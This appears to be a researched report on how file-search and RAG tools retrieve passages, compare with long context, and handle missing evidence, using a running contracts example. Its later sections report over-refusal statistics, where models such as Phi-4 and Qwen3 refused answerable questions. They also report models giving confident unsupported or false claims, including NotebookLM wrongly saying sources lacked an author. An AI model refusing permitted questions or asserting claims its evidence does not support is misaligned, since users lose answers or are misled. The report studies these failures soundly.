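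Zhang, Jia and Zhu (2026), in *Covering the Unseen*, illustrate the same problem with a question that asks who was deputy to the president who signed the Voting Rights Act. The answer requires one passage about who signed the act and another about that president's deputy. The question's embedding is closer to the first subject, so the five most similar passages are all about the signing. They prove that passages on the second subject are always left out when every passage on the first is closer to the question and there are enough of those to fill the available places. A larger embedding model does not help unless it changes that order.

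Even without crowding, average recall understates the difficulty of questions that need several passages. If a question needs three passages and the search finds each one 90% of the time, it finds all three only 73% of the time (0.9³), assuming that finding one passage doesn't affect the chance of finding another. It usually does, so the true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. For the liability question, the same calculation gives a 28% chance of finding all twelve clauses.

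The passages needed for the liability question may not all fit in the top 20. If each of the twelve contracts' caps appears in two overlapping passages, even a perfect ranking begins with 24 relevant passages, and the first 20 might come from only ten contracts. The tool could still be right by luck. If it misses one contract at random, the supplier with the lowest cap will be among the other eleven in 11 cases out of 12. The user can't tell whether the missing contract had the lowest cap unless the answer lists the contracts it compared.

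### What one embedding cannot represent

A question about many files can have almost any combination of passages as its correct result. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that a search with one embedding per passage cannot return every combination unless the embeddings are long enough. If d is the number of numbers in each embedding, then:

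number of possible sets of k passages ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

Here 2γ is the minimum gap in similarity required between the correct passages and the rest. Two questions with different correct sets need embeddings at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit in d dimensions.

For a collection the size of the twelve contracts, the formula sets a low minimum. With γ at 0.1, the value Weller and colleagues use, each embedding needs at least 42 numbers for a search to be able to return any possible set of 20 passages out of 1,189. OpenAI's older tool used 256. However, real embedding models do far worse than this minimum implies.

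To show this, the researchers wrote 50,000 short profiles of people and what they like, along with 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" Each question had two correct profiles. The best embedding models ranked at most about 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100. In a smaller version with just 46 profiles, the best model ranked fewer than 60% of them in its top two, although 12 numbers per embedding are enough in principle. Training a model on similar examples barely helped, so unfamiliarity with the task was not the main cause.

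Other methods did better. Keyword search was nearly perfect on the full set of profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them at once, along with all 46 profiles from the smaller version. When the researchers replaced items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the keyword score fell by more than 89%, while one embedding model's score fell by 39%. These results are a good argument for hybrid search and for having a more capable model compare the candidates.

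The profiles are an extreme case because each embedding represents dozens of unrelated likes, whereas a contract clause usually has one subject. The closest equivalent in the contracts is a long passage that covers insurance, confidentiality and notice. Weller and colleagues also accept that they cannot predict from their proof which combinations a model will miss, and that the proof does not cover searches that only need to find most of the correct passages.

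### Filters and quotas

Searching fewer files is the most direct way to stop one file from crowding out another. With only the cleaning contract selected, a 16,000-token budget covers up to 40% of the text searched instead of 3.3%.

The tool has to apply the filter before it ranks. If it picks the top 20 from all the files and then removes the other contracts, only two or three passages may be left. *CHSR-RRF* (2026), a search system for educational material, removes excluded documents before it computes any rankings, and OpenAI also applies its filters before searching. Filters can't help with the liability question, though, because all twelve contracts are relevant.

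A quota reserves places for each file. One passage from each contract takes 12 of the 20 places and guarantees that every supplier is represented, but the passage may not contain the cap. If the best-ranked passage in each contract is the right one 90% of the time, the tool gets all 12 right only 28% of the time, again assuming independence. Two passages per contract would improve the odds but require 24 places.

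Quotas also waste space on narrow questions. For the notice question, a quota of one passage per contract would fill eleven places with passages from the wrong suppliers. A tool would need to detect that a question is about every file before applying a quota.

### Choosing passages as a set

Diversity rules address repetition without counting files. The best-known, maximal marginal relevance or MMR, picks passages one at a time and penalizes each candidate for resembling those already chosen:

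score = λ × similarity to the question − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to a chosen passage

Suppose λ is 0.7 and the tool has already chosen the packaging contract's payment clause. An overlapping passage has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and 0.95 to the chosen clause, so it scores 0.275. The letter has a similarity of 0.65 to the question and 0.50 to the clause, so it scores 0.305 and the tool chooses it next.

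For the liability question, the same penalty can drop passages the user needs. Twelve liability caps in standard wording look like duplicates even though the amounts differ, so a diversity rule may keep two or three of them and fill the remaining places with other passages.

Zhang and colleagues instead try to choose passages that together cover every part of the question. Their system, GeoRAG, begins with 200 candidates from an ordinary search. A small language model writes 20 sub-questions, and the system keeps the ten that differ most from one another. It gives more weight to a sub-question if its search results overlap with the original candidates, which suggests that it is still on the subject, and if they include passages that no other sub-question found. Each candidate then receives a weight based on its similarity to the original question and to the sub-questions. The aim is to select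 the set with the highest coverage:

coverage = Σ (candidate's weight × its similarity to the closest selected passage)

The system adds one passage at a time, choosing whichever increases coverage the most. A near-copy of a selected passage adds almost no coverage, so the system tends to pick a passage that provides support for a part of the question that still lacks it. The researchers used a smoothed approximation of this formula, which averaged 45.4% correct answers on three of the tests, against 44.7% for the exact version.

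The study compared several ways of choosing five passages from the same 200. HotpotQA is a set of questions that each need two Wikipedia passages. The average covers six sets of questions.

| Method | Correct on HotpotQA | Average | Time to select |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five most similar passages | 33.8% | 47.2% | 0.4 ms |
| MMR | 37.2% | 49.6% | 15 ms |
| Reranker | 39.6% | 52.1% | 1,890 ms |
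| AdaGReS, a method that penalizes repetition | 41.5% | 52.8% | 96 ms |
| GeoRAG | 43.5% | 54.7% | 1,222 ms |

The reranker did well on average but did worse than AdaGReS on HotpotQA, probably because it still scores each passage separately. Including more passages does not always make up for choosing them less well. On HotpotQA, three passages chosen by GeoRAG led to 40.0% correct answers, compared with 36.2% for the ten most similar passages.

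The improvement seems to come from covering both halves of the question. The five most similar passages covered both for 38.6% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 74.7% for GeoRAG's five. The measure is lenient, since a passage counts if it is similar enough to the one that contains the evidence. Writing sub-questions was not enough on its own, as accuracy on HotpotQA dropped to 40.1% when the researchers used the same sub-questions to rank passages one by one.

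The main tests used a collection that contained the evidence for every question, along with similar passages. Zhang and colleagues repeated two of these tests on all of Wikipedia, about 21 million passages. On HotpotQA, the share of the evidence that appeared among the 200 candidates fell from 91.7% to 71.4%, and GeoRAG's advantage over using the five most similar passages fell from 9.7 points to 7.7. So the method still helps when the first search is less reliable, but it cannot select evidence that the search missed.

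Uploaded contracts would test GeoRAG differently from HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions have two parts, while the liability question has twelve, and GeoRAG keeps only ten sub-questions. The model that writes the sub-questions receives only the original question, so they wouldn't name the suppliers. The coverage formula relies on similarity, so it could count a passage about one supplier's cap as covering another's. GeoRAG looks better suited to questions like the payment question, where the evidence is in two differently worded documents.

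Another option is to combine passages instead of choosing between them. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MergeRAG, a system in which a language model condenses pairs of passages into shorter ones, keeping only what bears on the question, until the text fits the length limit. A low-ranked passage can then contribute a detail that a strict cutoff would discard. The paper reports gains of up to 11.5 points in exactly correct answers over other RAG methods.

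Guo, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model can hallucinate or lose information each time it merges text to condense it, so they limit how many times the same text goes through the model. This is a serious drawback for contracts. If a merge attached the security contract's 90 days to the cleaning contract, the answering model could faithfully repeat the text it received and still be wrong, and the error would not appear in any passage of the original files.

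## Reading whole files, retrieving once, or searching in steps

Ranking matters most in a tool that searches once and then answers. A tool can also skip the search and put the full text of every file in the context. Or it can let the model search, read the results and search again until it has enough to answer. Developers call this agentic search because the model chooses its next action.

### Three designs and four questions

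The designs differ in how well they suit the four questions about the twelve contracts and the letter.

| | Whole files in the context | One search | Searching in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice question | Works, at the highest cost | Works if the clause ranks high enough | Works, probably in a few searches |
| Liability question | Works if the model compares all twelve caps correctly | Likely to miss some suppliers | Works if the model searches every contract |
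| Payment question | The clause and the letter are both there | Works only if the letter ranks high enough | Works if the model looks for amendments |
| Spending question | The model can establish that no file has the total | The model can report only that the passages lack it | Several failed searches support a refusal but do not prove it right |
| Tokens processed | 480,000 | 16,000 | 312,000 for twelve searches |

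Putting whole files in the context removes the risk that a search will miss a clause. The model can still overlook the clause or attribute it to the wrong supplier, and that risk grows with the length of the context. If the system searches only once and gives the model the top 20 passages, the model doesn't receive a clause ranked 21st and cannot search again to find it.

A model that searches in steps can search again when it detects a gap in its results. For the liability question, it could search each contract by name and keep a list of the caps it has found. The payment question is harder for this design than it looks, because the first search returns a clause that gives 30 days. That seems to be a complete answer, so the model has no obvious reason to look for a letter that changes it.

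Searching in steps can also cost more than the size of the final context suggests, because the model usually processes everything in its context again after each search. If every search adds the same amount of text, the total for n searches is:

tokens processed = tokens per search × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose each search returns five passages of 800 tokens. After twelve searches the context holds 48,000 tokens, but the model has processed 312,000 in total because it rereads the earlier passages after each search. After fifteen searches the total is 480,000, the same as reading all twelve contracts once.

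Storing text between requests changes these costs. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, as with Anthropic's discount, the twelve searches cost about as much as 74,000 new tokens, and each further question about the full contracts costs about as much as 48,000. Someone with many questions about the same contracts might therefore pay less for whole files than for repeated searches, as long as the text stays in storage.

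### Long context against retrieval

Researchers call the whole-file design "long context". Early comparisons with retrieval gave conflicting results, and *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) recounts three of them. In one, a model with a 4,000-token window and simple retrieval matched a 16,000-token version of the same model that read full documents. In another, GPT-4 did better with whole documents than with retrieval, but used far more tokens. In the third, researchers put the retrieved passages back in their original order, and retrieval then beat whole documents.

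Some of the disagreement comes from questions that a model can answer from memory, which don't test either design. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, removed such questions and found that long context generally won, especially on questions about Wikipedia. Retrieval from summaries did about as well as long context, while retrieval of passages did worse. Retrieval did better than long context on dialogues and general questions.

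*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to the contracts example. The researchers asked 162 questions about the manuals for a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm, about 248,000 tokens in total. Two small models answered each question three ways, and a larger model compared their answers with expert-approved ones.

| Method | GPT-5.4 mini correct | GPT-5.4 nano correct | Average cost per question |
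| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three manuals | 75.9% | 70.4% | 11.8 cents |
| Embedding search | 67.3% | 63.6% | 0.5 cents |
| Keyword search | 62.3% | 59.3% | 0.5 cents |

Nano, the smaller and cheaper model, did better when given all the manuals than mini did with a search, but it cost seven times as much. Retrieval was not significantly faster or slower. The twelve contracts would not fit within either model's limit of 400,000 tokens. Even if they did, processing them at mini's price of $0.75 per million input tokens would cost 36 cents a question, compared with about 1.2 cents for 16,000 tokens of passages.

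Among 324 pairs of answers, long context was right and embedding search wrong in 52 cases, and the reverse happened in 27. Giving the model everything therefore seems to have made it miss some questions it could answer from a few passages. The grading also had a flaw that matters for any study of refusals. The grader marked some replies wrong even though they correctly stated that the manuals did not contain the answer, because the expert answer relied on outside information.

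In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared all three designs on 1,124 questions about 103 novels. They excluded questions that any of four leading models could answer without the book. In the one-search design, the model received the three most similar passages of 512 tokens each. In the stepwise design, it could search up to eight times. The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the models.

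| Model | One search | Searching in steps | Whole novel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 47.6% | 64.8% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8% | 40.3% | 7.8% |

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored low on whole novels mainly because most of the novels exceeded their context windows, and the researchers counted those cases as failures. When the novel fit, reading all of it scored on average 10.9 points higher than retrieving once and 4.4 points higher than searching in steps. GPT-4.1 mini gained almost nothing from reading the whole novel despite its million-token window, so a model with a large window doesn't necessarily use it well.

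The one-search design was at a severe disadvantage in this test because it retrieved only three passages of 512 tokens. That is about 1,500 tokens, a tenth of the 16,000-token budget in the contracts example. Retrieving more text would probably have narrowed the gap.

Du and colleagues also found that some models often gave wrong answers after one search when they could have declined to answer. These models tended to score higher in the one-search design, where some of their guesses were right, and lower when searching in steps, apparently because they stopped before finding the evidence. For the payment question, such a model would be the most likely to stop at 30 days.

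A well-planned search can also beat giving the model whole documents, even when they fit in its context window. *FinSAgent* (2026) describes a system in which several models plan the search of company filings. On a set of questions that mostly concern a single annual report, the system scored 3.32 for correctness, compared with 2.98 for a model given the entire filing. The model with the entire filing got 64 of 143 questions fully right, though its answers were clearer. The researchers who built the system ran the comparison themselves. They compared an elaborate system with a single prompt, so the result does not isolate the effect of retrieval.

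*Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) describes the recent literature as contradictory, but most of these results fit a rule in *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025). Long context works better when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents, and retrieval works better when the evidence is sparse and the search is accurate. By that rule, long context suits the liability question and retrieval suits the notice question. The tests by Hamilton and Du and their colleagues show that long context can also work better on ordinary questions if the files fit in the context window and the model handles long text well.

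Hamilton and colleagues suggest combining the designs. A tool could retrieve by default, then load full documents if the search looks unreliable or the question needs several pieces of evidence. It could also identify the relevant manual and load only that. For the notice question, loading the whole cleaning contract would take 40,000 tokens, a twelfth of the full set. No clause in it would be left out, but the tool would still have to choose the right contract.

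### Agents compared with people

Retrieval is the only option for collections far larger than any context window. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a test of 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDFs. The PDFs contain 12.2 million tokens, about 25 times as many as the contracts. The researchers ran 500 of the questions through OpenAI's and Google's file search services, which they treated as one-pass systems. They also let models search by keyword and view pages over several steps, usually up to ten.

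| Model | Its maker's file search | Keyword search in steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.6% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.8% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.5% | 66.9% |

Searching in steps helped the OpenAI models a lot, especially on questions that needed more than one document, where GPT-5 rose from 25% to 74%. Gemini 3 Pro gained little overall, and on questions across documents it did about as well with file search (75%) as with searching in steps (73%).

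The systems compared differ in more than the number of searches. The models that searched in steps received images of the pages, and 58% of the questions benefit from seeing a table, form or other visual feature. The researchers also used an older OpenAI service that has since shut down. The OpenAI results therefore show how much better a tool can do than that service, but they do not prove that the extra searches account for all of the improvement.

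People who used the same keyword search got 82.2% right, the same as Gemini 3 Pro, but they searched more efficiently. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly with their first query, while Gemini 3 Pro answered about 12% and needed later searches to reach the same score. People solved 54 questions that the model missed, and the model solved 53 that people missed. When people received the right pages instead of searching for them, their score rose to 99.4%.

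The test set deliberately includes 100 questions, out of 500, that no current model could solve. The plateau of about 80%, which the study attributes to the limits of current search, is therefore partly a result of how the questions were chosen. This choice also makes the comparison with people harsher on the models than it appears.

Across all the models that searched in steps, 36% of errors came from using the wrong document, 23% from using the wrong page of the right document, and 29% from misreading the right page. Refusals made up 13%. Using the wrong document accounted for a smaller share of the strongest models' errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the wrong document for 4.0% of questions but misread the right page for 8.6%. The better models also changed their search terms more after a failed search, while the weakest barely changed them.

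Another design gave models more freedom by letting them write programs to work through the entire collection and send pieces of it to other models, but this did not improve accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 70.5% of questions correctly with this design, compared with 80.6% when it used the keyword search. It processed over 270 million tokens at a cost of $850, or about $1.70 a question.

Searching a single long document may take very few steps. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026), a model with six tools for looking through a document typically made only two tool calls per question. It beat the best one-pass system on one set of questions and tied it on another. An older system that relied on compressed summaries often missed the right page and lost details from lists and tables.

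### Searching a workplace archive

In *AGORA*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on a harder task. They collected 9,664 workplace documents, totalling 372 million tokens, from eight fields such as law, finance and health. Each of the 362 questions has a single number as its answer and requires evidence from several files, which may use different units or definitions. The models could search the files and run calculations through a command line for up to 200 turns or an hour.

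The best of the eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 59.4% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.5 followed with 54.7%, and the three weakest models scored between 3% and 11%. On a sample of 40 questions, graduate researchers with a simple text search got 33 right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 24.

These questions are harder than a typical user's because the researchers threw out every question that three models, including GPT-5.5, all answered correctly. Two other models solved 92% and 95% of a sample of the discarded questions. The software that connects the model to the files also affects scores. On a subset of 104 questions, GPT-5.5's score rose from 54.8% to 68.3% when the researchers switched to a more elaborate program.

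The researchers used the same 104 questions to test how much the arrangement of files can affect a search. They gave the model only the documents from the right field, the documents from all eight fields in separate folders, or the documents from all eight fields in one pile.

| Files available | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right field only | 54.8% | 46.2% |
| All eight fields, in folders | 56.7% | 40.4% |
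| All eight fields, in one pile | 38.5% | 37.5% |

The extra documents did not reduce GPT-5.5's accuracy as long as folders separated them. Without folders, it lost 17 correct answers out of 57. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost about six points even with folders, so folders do not protect every model. For a set of contracts, clear file names could plausibly serve the same purpose as folders.

The stronger models mostly failed by skipping a document they needed, taking the wrong value from the right document or ignoring part of the question. The researchers count invented answers and forgotten findings as hallucination. These affected less than 12% of questions for each of the five strongest models and about 40% for small models. GPT-5.5 ran out of room, turns or time on 24.6% of the questions. Very long searches usually ended in a wrong answer, perhaps because harder questions take longer. In *SagaScale*,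 too, accuracy fell as the number of searches grew.

These tests predate the newest models, so the scores probably understate what the best current tools can do. They also use collections at least 25 times the size of the twelve contracts.

### How Claude and ChatGPT choose

Claude lets users keep files in a project and ask about them in any of that project's chats. According to Anthropic's *What are projects?*, a project on a paid plan switches to retrieval automatically when its files approach the context limit, which increases its capacity by up to ten times. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, that would be up to 2 million tokens, or 50 contracts of 40,000 tokens each.

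Adding one file can therefore change how Claude answers questions about all the others. Four contracts total 160,000 tokens and would probably fit in the context under the same limit. A fifth would bring the total to the limit and trigger retrieval. A user who then compared the liability caps in the first four contracts might get a different answer, even though those contracts hadn't changed.

Anthropic's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Projects* states that accuracy in this mode remains consistent with having everything in the context. Given the results above, that would be surprising for questions like the liability one. *What are projects?* also claims the same quality, but it doesn't give test results, the exact point at which retrieval begins, or the number of passages Claude receives.

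ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, combines reading files directly with retrieval. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that the tool puts up to 110,000 tokens from the uploaded files straight into the context and all the text into a search index. If several files together exceed the limit, the tool divides 55,000 tokens equally among them, then another 55,000 in proportion to how much of each file remains.

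For the twelve contracts and the letter, each file's equal share is about 4,200 tokens, which is more than enough for the whole letter. Each contract then gets about 4,600 more, for a total of 8,800 tokens, or 11 of its 50 pages. This suits the payment question, because the model receives the letter no matter how it ranks in a search. It may not suit the notice question, because the tool includes text from the beginning of a single long file. If it does the same with several files, the model would see a termination clause on page 40 only if a search retrieved it.

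According to the same guide, ChatGPT searches once per question with OpenAI's GPT models and typically two or three times with its o-series models, which reason before answering. The o-series models can adjust each search to what the last one found, but they may struggle with questions that need more than three searches, such as the liability question. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT can have trouble comparing several large files and advises users to ask about one item at a time. A user who asked twelve separate questions about liability caps would then have to compare the answers themselves.

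The guide describes models with a 128,000-token window and states that the details may change, so the current limits could be different. It does not give the number of passages each search returns. OpenAI's file search tool for developers gives the model more choice by letting it decide whether to search at all. This can cause another kind of failure, in which a model that is confident in an answer never searches the files.

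A file can also be far larger than the part that ChatGPT reads directly. OpenAI accepts text files of up to 2 million tokens, and 110,000 tokens is less than 6% of that.

### What Gemini Notebook's promise covers

NotebookLM became popular as a tool that answers from the user's own sources. In June 2026 Google gave it a cloud computer on which it can write and run code (Sood, 2026, *Google just made NotebookLM a lot more useful with its biggest upgrade*). It can also find new sources during a chat, although the user chooses which to include. Google AI Ultra subscribers and business customers with the same access got the upgrade first. In July the product became Gemini Notebook, and Google's *Gemini Notebook* (2026) describes it as "grounded in the information you trust".

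Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook* states that chat responses "only use data from your sources". The same page describes chat features that search the web and run code, and says that users can chat without sources, so the statement can't apply to every reply. Google does not specify which replies it covers. It most likely covers ordinary questions about the selected sources, with the newer features as an exception.

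Even on that reading, "your sources" can include web pages that the tool found and the user imported. An answer to the payment question could therefore cite an imported article on typical payment terms without breaking the promise. Code run for the spending question could also multiply the prices in the packaging contract by quantities that the model had assumed, so the total would not come from a source.

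The promise also does not mean that the tool used every relevant source. An answer of "30 days" uses only data from the packaging contract, as promised, but is wrong because it leaves out the letter.

Users can check an answer by hovering over a citation to read the quoted text, or by selecting it to see the quote in context. This may not work for the letter, because Google says the tool cites very short sources as a whole. The user would then have to read the page, which would not take long.

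A free notebook can contain up to 50 sources of 500,000 words each, or 25 million words in total. That is about 33 million tokens, far too many for a context window of one million. Google's advice to name a source in the question to narrow the search also implies that the tool selects text. Google's help pages on chat and on sources do not specify how much text it selects, whether it ever reads a small notebook in full, or when it searches again.

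### When NotebookLM stopped finding sources

In February 2026, users posting in *Critical Regression*, a thread on Google's forum for AI developers, reported that NotebookLM could no longer find material when it searched a whole notebook. Nobody tested these reports systematically.

One NotebookLM user had about 300 merged PDFs and asked for the conclusions of a particular article. NotebookLM replied that the information was missing and that it could find only fragments, such as a figure and a table. When the user asked who had written the article, it gave names from the table's footnotes. Another user asked about the Japanese writer Fukuzawa Yukichi, whose selected essays were in the notebook under that title. NotebookLM replied that the sources did not mention anyone called Fukuzawa, then brought up Francis Fukuyama, whose work was also in the notebook.

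Both users got the right answer when they selected only the file that contained it, so NotebookLM must have been able to read those files. The fault was probably in how it searched or selected text across the notebook. The reply about Fukuzawa was also a false claim about all the sources, and a failed search is not enough evidence for such a claim.

The users blamed a recent switch to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Google replied that it had released a fix but did not explain the cause, and both users confirmed that their questions worked again. When a user is told that something is missing, selecting a single file is a good way to check, but the user has to know which file to select, and someone who had forgotten about the packaging letter would have no reason to try it.

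## What the model does when the evidence is missing

When a search misses the answer, it still returns its 20 highest-ranked passages, and the model has to detect from their text alone that the answer is missing.

### What counts as sufficient context

Joren and colleagues call context sufficient if it supports at least one plausible answer, even a wrong one. A tool can check for this using only the question and the context, before anyone knows the right answer.

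Sufficiency is stricter than relevance. The price list is relevant to the spending question but not sufficient to answer it. Sufficiency also differs from entailment, which starts from a known answer and tests whether the text supports it. Any context that entails a known answer is sufficient, but sufficient context does not always entail the correct answer. The old payment clause, for example, is sufficient on its own but does not entail the correct answer of 45 days.

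The definition lets a model combine facts from several passages but not supply a missing one. In the study's example, knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to say where Bob was born. If the passages contradict each other, the context is insufficient unless it also shows how to choose between the answers. The clause and the letter give different numbers but are sufficient together, because the letter makes clear that it changes the clause.

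### An automatic rater

Joren and colleagues needed a program to sort well over a thousand questions this way. They labeled 115 question-context pairs by hand, many with text that was on topic but insufficient, and compared five methods against those labels.

| Method | Needs the right answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example | No | 93.0% |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained to rate text | No | 87.8% |
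| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions only | No | 87.0% |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% |
| Looking for the right answer in the text | Yes | 80.9% |

The best rater first lists the smaller questions that the answer depends on. It then answers each from the text and gives a verdict. It made eight mistakes in 115 cases, and with so few cases its true accuracy could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

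FLAMe can process only a small amount of text at once, so the researchers split the context into 1,600-token pieces and counted the whole context as sufficient if any single piece was. That rule would fail on the liability question, because no single piece is likely to contain all twelve caps.

### Results with and without sufficient context

The main experiment used three sets of questions. FreshQA has 452 questions about facts that change over time, with web pages that people chose to support the answers. The researchers also used 500 Musique questions, which each require two to four linked facts and come with 20 snippets, and 500 HotpotQA questions, for which they retrieved five Wikipedia passages each. They limited the context to 6,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference to how often the context was sufficient. The rater found sufficient context for 77% of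 the FreshQA questions, 45% of the Musique questions and about 44% of the HotpotQA questions.

The table gives the share of correct answers, first with sufficient context and then with insufficient context.

| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% / 41.2% | 83.4% / 49.5% | 67.5% / 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% / 44.1% | 83.4% / 61.4% | 71.9% / 59.5% |
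| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% / 33.3% | 74.0% / 40.4% | 66.7% / 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% / 6.9% | 23.3% / 10.1% | 64.1% / 37.9% |

Even with sufficient context, the three larger models failed to answer between 11% and 33% of the questions correctly. Sometimes the text contradicted the reference answer, so a model that read it correctly was still marked wrong. In other cases the model had all the facts but combined them incorrectly. All four models date from May to August 2024, so current models probably make fewer such mistakes.

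The larger models were also often right without sufficient context, 35–62% of the time according to the paper's summary and 33–61% in its detailed results. Memory explains much of this, since the questions are about public facts, but the pattern remained after the researchers removed questions that the models could answer without any text. Some questions have only two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time. In other cases the text supplied one needed fact and the model remembered the other, or the question was ambiguous and the model picked the intended meaning. The rater and the program that graded the answers also made mistakes.

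Little of this would help with private contracts. A model's training can't supply the contents of the cleaning contract, though the model could still guess a yes-or-no answer. The 115 hand-labeled cases are a better guide because the researchers chose challenging questions that depend on the context. When the context was insufficient, the three larger models answered only 10% to 23% of these questions correctly.

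### Whether retrieval makes models refuse less

Joren and colleagues report that models refused to answer less often when they were given retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Retrieval is meant to make more questions answerable, so a fall in refusals is a problem only if the model stops refusing questions that it still lacks the evidence to answer.

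The paper does not make clear which questions these figures cover. Gemini's 100% refusal rate without retrieval is for FreshQA alone. Claude answered about 64% of FreshQA questions correctly with retrieval, so it cannot have refused 52% of them. The figures after retrieval therefore probably cover only the questions with insufficient context. If so, Gemini refused every FreshQA question when it had no text, but when the text was insufficient, it refused fewer than one in five questions and answered about 40% wrongly.

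Rashtchian and Juan report a similar figure for Gemma. Its share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. They suggest that any added text makes a model more confident. The questions with insufficient context may also have been harder, which would explain part of the rise.

*CLADE* (2026) allows for this by measuring how much a page changes refusals compared with asking the same questions without one. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a page that did not mention the answer raised refusals by 28.5 points, the opposite of the earlier result. A page that gave only the answer's general category raised them by 14.7 points, though one of the three models showed almost no difference between the two kinds of page. Many of the extra answers the models gave with the category page were wrong. When the page named the answer, 84% to 95% of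 the models' answers were correct, compared with 46% to 59% when it gave only the category.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that irrelevant text can increase refusals. Models given only irrelevant passages often refused questions they could have answered correctly.

These results are consistent with each other if models tend to refuse when the text is clearly unrelated to the question and to guess when it is related but lacks the answer. A search engine ranks passages by similarity to the question, so it mostly returns related text. For the notice question, that could be a clause that lets either party end the contract "on written notice" without giving the number of days.

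### Newer models and instructions to refuse

In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) ran a larger test on 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, then asked 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions they should have refused.

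The more cautious models often refused questions they had the evidence to answer. Phi-4 answered the smallest share of questions that lacked evidence (40.0%), but it also refused 18.3% of those that had it. Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% of the questions that lacked evidence and refused 27.0% of those that had it. The larger Qwen3-32B answered more of the questions that lacked evidence (48.7%) and refused far fewer of those that had it (11.7%), so larger models are not always more cautious.

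An instruction worked much better in Mohammadi (2026), *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. The models received three-part questions and reference material that often covered only some of the parts. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim for 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 90%. When Mohammadi instructed them to answer only from the material and to point out any part it did not cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. The rates were 2% and 9% when a stricter model judged the answers.

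Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. For instance, the material stated that most programs require a test score of 6.5, but the model answered that the required score is 6.5. Similarly, the model could shorten "60 days unless the parties agree otherwise" in a contract to "60 days", giving the user a real number from the right clause but omitting the condition.

Mohammadi's test had only 30 cases, all written by one person. Its gaps were also easier to detect than many in the test by Chen and colleagues, because the three parts of each question depended on separate knowledge. Chen and colleagues' passages could name all the right people and places but lack one connecting fact. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small models, likewise found that an instruction to refuse works well when evidence is missing but not when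 it is misleading. Telling a model to answer only from the files is therefore worthwhile, but the instruction is least reliable when the search returns something close to the answer.

### Where the errors come from

A tool's total error rate depends on how often the evidence is sufficient and how often the model is wrong in each case:

total error = share sufficient × error with evidence + share insufficient × error without evidence

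Suppose the evidence is sufficient for 80% of questions, and the model is wrong 5% of the time when the evidence is sufficient and 50% of the time when it isn't.

| Change | Calculation | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% | 14% |
| Evidence sufficient for 90% of questions | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% | 9.5% |
| Half as many errors without evidence | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% | 9% |
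| Half as many errors with evidence | 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 50% | 12% |
| Better evidence and half as many errors without it | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% | 7% |

Questions without sufficient evidence are a fifth of all questions but account for 10 of the 14 percentage points of error. Better search and better refusals reduce total error by about the same amount, but better search is more useful to the user. If the model never refuses when it has the evidence, better search raises the share of correct, supported answers from 76% to 85.5%. Better refusals leave it at 76% because they only replace wrong answers with "I don't know".

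Telling the model to refuse when evidence is missing can also make it withhold correct answers, which the error rate doesn't count. If the instruction that halves the errors also makes the model refuse 10% of the questions it has evidence for, it prevents five wrong answers per 100 questions but loses up to eight right ones.

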